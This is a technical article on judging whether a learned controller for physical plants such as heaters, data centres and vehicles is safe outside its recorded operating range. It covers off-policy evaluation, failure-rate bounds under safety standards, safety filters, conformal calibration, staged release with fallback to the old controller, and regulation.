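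The size of a saving also depends on the existing controller it is measured against. Luo and colleagues tuned the old rules first, which makes their result more convincing. In the two data centres, the learned controllers coordinated many units that PID loops had controlled separately. This is a real advantage, but a conventional controller designed to coordinate the units might have gained some of it too. The trials show that learning can improve on existing systems, but not how much of the improvement required learning.

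Published trials are probably a favourable sample. Researchers screen policies offline before trying them on a plant, and companies have little reason to write about a pilot they stopped early. The Darmstadt report is valuable partly because it gives its poor results in full, which a research factory can do more easily than a manufacturer. Nobody knows how many unsuccessful trials have gone unreported, so an owner cannot use the published success rate to estimate the chance that a new deployment will work.

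## What evidence should a learned controller need before it leaves the recorded operating range?

We can infer little from published trials, so the case for each new controller has to rest largely on evidence from its own plant. Part of that case concerns states and inputs never recorded there. Good scores on old records and a long history without accidents are common kinds of evidence, but they provide very little information about those states and inputs.

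### Scoring a new controller on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from data recorded under another policy. The standard method weights the recorded outcomes. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the identity

average loss under π = average over the records of [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × ℓ,

where π₀ is the incumbent's policy, π is the new one, and ℓ is the loss that followed action a in situation x. If the new policy would choose an action twice as often as the incumbent did, each record of that action counts double.

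The thermostat in the earlier example chose 40 per cent power at random on one occasion in 50, whereas a new policy would always choose it. Out of 10,000 such occasions, 200 records get a weight of 50 and the other 9,800 get a weight of zero. The resulting estimate of the new policy's performance is noisy but usable. If the thermostat had never chosen 40 per cent, there would be no records from which to make the estimate.

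*DOLCE* (2025) describes the bias in unsupported regions as irreducible, because the data contain no information about outcomes there. Analysts often discard or cap large weights to steady the estimate, but the estimate then typically applies to different situations from the ones they asked about.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail badly when the policy that produced the data had no randomness. Its solution relies on randomness in what users click, which has no obvious equivalent in a boiler house. It also mentions a study that pooled data from several countries or hospitals. The equivalent here would be pooling data from similar buildings with different thermostat settings. Even with some random variation in the data, neither method tested in the NeoRL benchmark could reliably pick the best policy.

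If the archive contains no accidents, ℓ is zero in every row, so the weighted average is zero for every policy the method can score, including one that would wreck the plant within a day.

### What ten years without a failure proves

Suppose a plant has run for ten years, or 87,600 hours, without a dangerous failure. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5 per cent when

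λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

Ten years of continuous operation without a dangerous failure rules out failure rates above 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95 per cent confidence. This record is still compatible with an average of one dangerous failure every 3.3 years.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that continuous control functions fall under functional safety if safety depends on them during normal operation. For continuous operation, Intertek (2026) gives the lowest level, SIL 1, as at least 10⁻⁶ but less than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The ten-year record is too short to demonstrate even the upper limit of SIL 1, which would take 34 years without a failure. Demonstrating the upper limit of SIL 4 would take about 34,000 years.

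No designer could meet such targets by waiting. The standard also requires fault-tolerant hardware, measures against systematic design errors, a reliability calculation and continued monitoring in service.

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, limits how reliable engineers may assume an ordinary control system to be. According to a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis, the lowest rate they may assume under clause 8.2.2 is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Engineers who assume a lower rate for a control loop are in effect treating it as a SIL 1 safety controller.

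All the hours in this calculation were recorded under the existing controller, so a new controller starts with none. The learned policy in the Chinese data centre ran for more than 2,000 hours without violating its temperature limits. By the same formula, the upper bound on its violation rate is 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, or about 13 violations a year. That bound may be low enough for a comfort limit, but it is too high for a limit that prevents an explosion.

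#### Carrying old evidence over

Some of the evidence recorded before operating conditions change may still count afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that has driven in a city in winter without failing and must now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because adverse situations make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. The assessor also states how confident they are that the failure rate is low in each season. The paper's method then calculates the lowest confidence in summer safety consistent with all these beliefs.

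In the numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving helped less and less. The winter record counts only because the assessor believes that summer is no worse. The vehicle stayed the same, and weather and traffic statistics could support that belief. A plant owner who changes the controller and leaves the recorded range has no such statistics, because the old records do not show whether the new way of running the plant is worse.

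### A filter that allows for every model

One cautious response is to build a safety filter that permits an action only if it is safe under every model that fits the records. The heater shows how little this can allow. Let δ = u + 0.8x be the departure from the thermostat's rule. The records fix a − 0.8b at 0.5, so every model that fits them predicts

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + bδₖ + wₖ,

where b is unknown. Suppose that the room must stay within 4 °C of its target and that the disturbance never exceeds 1 °C. If δ is zero, a room at the limit is within 3 °C of the target at the next step, whatever b is. The thermostat's own action is therefore always safe. If b could be any number, it is also the only action the filter can permit, since for any other action some value of b would take the room past its limit.

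The table shows what the filter permits when the room is 2 °C too warm, ignoring the heater's own limits.

| What the engineer knows about b | Permitted departure from the thermostat's action (units of power) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Between 0 and 2, from the heater's rating | −2 to 1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6, from a nine-day test | −6.7 to 3.3 |

The last row uses the test described earlier, with a margin of two standard errors, so its guarantee holds with about 95 per cent confidence. The test more than triples how far the controller can move in each direction.

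*Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) excludes the case in the first row by assumption. It requires data that pass the rank test on states and inputs described earlier, so that the set of possible models stays bounded. The heater log fails this test.

#### Nonlinear plants

Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*, build a filter of this type for plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The engineer starts with an approximate model and must know how quickly its errors can change from one state to another. A record taken in state xᵢ with input uᵢ then limits the possible errors in another state x to within

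εᵢ(x) = (L_f + L_g‖uᵢ‖) ‖x − xᵢ‖,

where L_f and L_g bound how fast the errors in f and g can change. The further x is from the record, the less the record helps. The filter considers every error compatible with all the records and chooses the input closest to the controller's proposal that is safe for all of them.

For a plant with m inputs, Taylor and colleagues prove that m + 1 records with sufficiently different inputs keep the set of possible errors bounded in every state. For a single heater, two records at different power levels are enough. But the set can be very large far from those records, and it is small only near states where the recorded inputs varied.

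They also prove exactly when the filter fails to find an input it can approve. Suppose the data are consistent with a model in which the plant is approaching its limit too fast and the input cannot slow it. No input is safe under that model, so the filter cannot approve any. A lack of excitation in the data can therefore leave the filter with no input to approve just when the plant needs correcting.

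Their theory assumes unlimited inputs and noise-free data, although they say it can accommodate bounded noise. They tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum. The bounds on L_f and L_g have to come from outside the records, like the heater's rating in the table. Schoellig and colleagues find similar requirements across the field. Gaussian processes, for example, need a prior assumption about how smoothly the dynamics vary. Model-free reinforcement learning needs little prior knowledge but has no built-in guarantee of stability or safety.

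### Filters learned from examples

Designers can also train the filter itself on recorded data. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a barrier function B(x), which should be positive wherever the controller can still keep the system safe. Let ℓ(x) be the current safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. The barrier then satisfies

B(xₜ) = min{ℓ(xₜ), max B(xₜ₊₁)},

where the maximum is over the available actions. A state is thus no safer than its current margin, and no safer than the best state reachable from it.

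The records do not show what other actions would have led to, so the method replaces the maximum over actions with an estimate weighted towards the better recorded outcomes, as implicit Q-learning does. If the existing controller is deterministic and there are no disturbances, each state has only one recorded outcome, so the barrier describes only the safety of that controller's own actions.

While the system is running, the filter changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep B from falling too fast. It uses a learned dynamics model to calculate how the action affects B. If the model had the sign of the response wrong, as in the heater example where heating appeared to cool the room, the filter would push the system towards the limit.

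Tayal and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, with 500 episodes per evaluation. They applied the filter to a policy that imitated the recorded driving.

| Version | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Imitation without a filter | 48.92% |
| Filter using learned dynamics | 98.28% |
| Filter using the true dynamics | 99.52% |
| Barrier also trained with learned dynamics | 94.64% |

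The filter prevented nearly all the failures. With learned dynamics, 1.7 per cent of episodes were unsafe, compared with 0.5 per cent with the true dynamics. Each figure has a reported spread of about half a percentage point, so the ratio between them is uncertain. Training the barrier through the learned model did more harm, which Tayal and colleagues attribute to the model's predictions for actions outside the data.

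The records in this test included unsafe driving, which the imitating policy reproduced, so the barrier could learn from failures. Most plant archives would be less informative about danger, because a well-run plant has few failures to record. Tayal and colleagues also state that nobody has formally verified the learned barrier and that its guarantees remain empirical.

### Error margins from old data

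Conformal calibration sets error margins for a model without assuming that the model is correct. An engineer measures the model's errors on records not used in training and chooses a margin that contains, say, 95 per cent of them. The next error then has about a 95 per cent chance of falling within the margin, provided it comes from the same process as the calibration errors.

A new policy violates this condition. Suppose the disturbance in the heater log has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The false model with a = 0.3 and b = −0.25 makes the same errors on the log as the true model, so calibration gives both a 95 per cent margin of about 0.2 °C. If a new controller then departs from the thermostat's rule by one unit of power, the false model's prediction is wrong by 0.75 °C before counting the disturbance, so the error almost never falls within the margin.

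Reweighting can correct the margins for a policy fixed in advance, if the old data include its actions. Prinster and colleagues point out that designers usually compare many candidates and pick the most ambitious one that looks safe. This favours candidates that happen to look safer in the data than they are. It also makes the chosen policy depend on the calibration data, so the usual guarantee no longer holds.

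The paper's own method includes the choice of policy in the calibration. It caps the ratio π(a | x)/π₀(a | x) at a threshold β and searches outwards from the safe policy. It stops before the weighted risk estimate, with a conservative correction, exceeds the user's chosen level. The guarantee covers average loss and holds for finite data.

In the earlier example, the thermostat chose 40 per cent power on one occasion in 50. With a threshold of five, a new policy could choose it on at most one occasion in ten. If the thermostat never chose it, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the thermostat's is infinite, so the new policy could not choose it under any threshold. The method also assumes that the environment does not change. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and biomolecular design, but not on a plant.

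Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the margins during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses it to decide when a learned filter should switch from the proposed action to a backup policy. The adjustment depends on comparing each prediction with the outcome, so it can make the filter more cautious after an error but cannot prevent the first error. The backup policy is the safest one under the learned approximation, and the paper does not assume that it is safe on the real system.

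### Releasing the controller in stages

The missing evidence has to come partly from running the new controller, first where a mistake would do little harm. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. A new type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights in service. Test flights therefore cannot support a prediction for the type's whole lifetime, so the approach requires confidence only in, say, the first six months with a small fleet. That period then provides evidence for the next one, with a larger fleet.

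*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a formal version of staged deployment for autonomous vehicles. It ties each stage to a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period.

If operating hours were the only evidence, a learned controller could extend its range only very slowly. After T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. At that rate, the risk of a failure stays below 1 per cent only for the next T/300 hours, so 2,000 hours without one would justify fewer than seven more. In the aircraft argument, much of the confidence comes from how engineers developed and checked the software. A learned controller needs similar support from physics, tests of its response and protection that does not depend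 on it.

#### From advice to control

A plant can begin in advisory mode, in which the controller recommends actions and operators decide whether to take them. This period can reveal the same faults as shadow mode, and engineers can use it to run sensitivity tests like those on the chiller models. The effect of following the advice is harder to measure, because operators tend to follow the recommendations they already trust. To address this, engineers can toss a coin for each recommendation that operators approve and carry it out only on heads. The difference in outcomes between the approved recommendations that were carried out and those that were not then shows the effect of following the advice. The tosses also add excitation to the records.

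The controller can then act on its own within narrow limits around the incumbent's action. This stage should test a prediction that could turn out wrong. Suppose the new controller changes the heater's gain from −0.8 to −0.4. If b is 0.5, each temperature deviation should shrink to 0.7 of its size by the next step. If b is 0.25, which fits the old records equally well, the deviation should shrink to 0.6 of its size. Distinguishing the two by three standard errors takes about 460 readings, or 38 hours at five-minute intervals. The engineer should write down the acceptable range beforehand, because a surprising result is easy to explain away later.

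Trouble-free operation within the first limits is weak evidence about what happens beyond them. Engineers need to run planned tests near the proposed limits before widening the current ones. If the measured response differs from the model's prediction, they should keep the current limits until they find out why.

#### Returning to the incumbent controller

Control should return to the incumbent automatically when a measurement comes too close to a limit, a sensor fails, the filter finds no permitted action or the prediction errors exceed those seen in testing. This must happen early enough for the incumbent to recover the plant. In the heater example, the thermostat can recover the room from anywhere within its limits. Few archives can show that the incumbent would recover the plant from new states, so engineers should rehearse the handover from each new range before relying on it.

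The incumbent controller also has to be ready to take over. If a PI controller has kept adding up errors while disconnected, it may make a large, sudden move when reconnected. To prevent this, its internal sum should follow the input the plant is actually receiving.

Each stage provides data for the next. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment as a repeated cycle of operation, offline analysis and redeployment, with people overseeing the analysis. The survey concerns systems that interact with people, such as health apps, but the cycle also suits a plant. If data from one stage show that b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the filter can safely permit larger departures in the next.

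### Why the checks must continue

A learned controller moves the plant to new states as soon as it takes over. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) estimates the size of this shift for small errors in a neural network. For a plant with one state variable, the shift is roughly the error's effect in one step divided by 1 − φ, where φ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step.

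Suppose an error in the network keeps adding 0.2 units of power to the heater, which warms the room by 0.1 °C each step. If the thermostat is still running, half of any temperature error remains after each step (φ = 0.5), and the room settles 0.2 °C too warm. Without the thermostat, 90% remains (φ = 0.9), and the room settles 1 °C too warm. Lippi recommends keeping the original controller as an inner loop for stability and having the network add corrections to it.

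The network can also keep learning during operation, but good control then leaves it little variation to learn from. Lippi calls this an "identifiability trap". In Lippi's simulations of an oscillator, small, bounded updates limited the drift. A network that no longer learned performed poorly, and one without a cap on the size of each update responded too strongly to brief disturbances.

Frequent updates also make the safety record harder to interpret. In the commercial cooling plants, the team retrained the model every day, so each version ran for only about a day. A day without a violation rules out only violation rates above about one every eight hours. The three-month record is better evidence about the whole procedure, including the retraining, the tests before release and the fallback rules, but it stops being evidence about the current system if someone changes that procedure.

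#### Ageing equipment

The plant can change while the controller stays the same. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a safety filter when its assumptions become outdated. A simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among ten obstacles. The filter kept the distance to each obstacle greater than the braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its braking force.

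Stolz and colleagues designed the filter for a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, then varied both. If the force falls to 0.5, the braking distance is four times as long, but an outdated filter still uses the original distance. Collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. Updating the filter's values eliminated collisions in all the cases tested, though the filter intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the controller as well made little difference in many cases, which they attribute partly to the simplicity of the task.

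In these tests, the simulator gave the filter the new mass and braking force directly. In a plant, someone has to notice the change, and a feedback controller may hide it, as with the fouled heat exchanger. A small, permanent probing signal can reveal such changes. For the heater, the gentlest of the signals compared earlier would give a new estimate of b every 35 days.

### What standards and authorities ask for

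Engineers had a similar debate about programmable controllers in the 1980s. Lundteigen recalls that many distrusted them for safety functions because software was harder to verify than relays and its faults could stay hidden for years. The first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. The parts now in use date from 2010, before the recent growth of learned control.

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes the risks of using AI in or alongside safety functions and ways to reduce them. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical plants. The principles call for human oversight and ways to fail safely, which fits a staged release with a fallback. Both documents are guidance and set no binding requirements.

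The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out "learning assurance", a process for justifying confidence in a trained model. Applicants define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions. The guidance is for models that stop learning before approval, so it would not fit a controller retrained every day.

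The EU AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose, and to reflect the setting in which the system will operate. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for some other types of system, after an amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A controller that only saves energy, with separate equipment protecting the plant, may not count as a safety component.

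None of these documents appears to explicitly require evidence of excitation. The closest requirement is for representative data, but ten years of thermostat records represent a room's normal operation very well without showing what the heater does. An assessor could argue that such data are not complete for choosing heater settings. That would mean asking how much the inputs varied independently of the measured state, and how accurately the developer had measured the control response in each region where the controller would operate.
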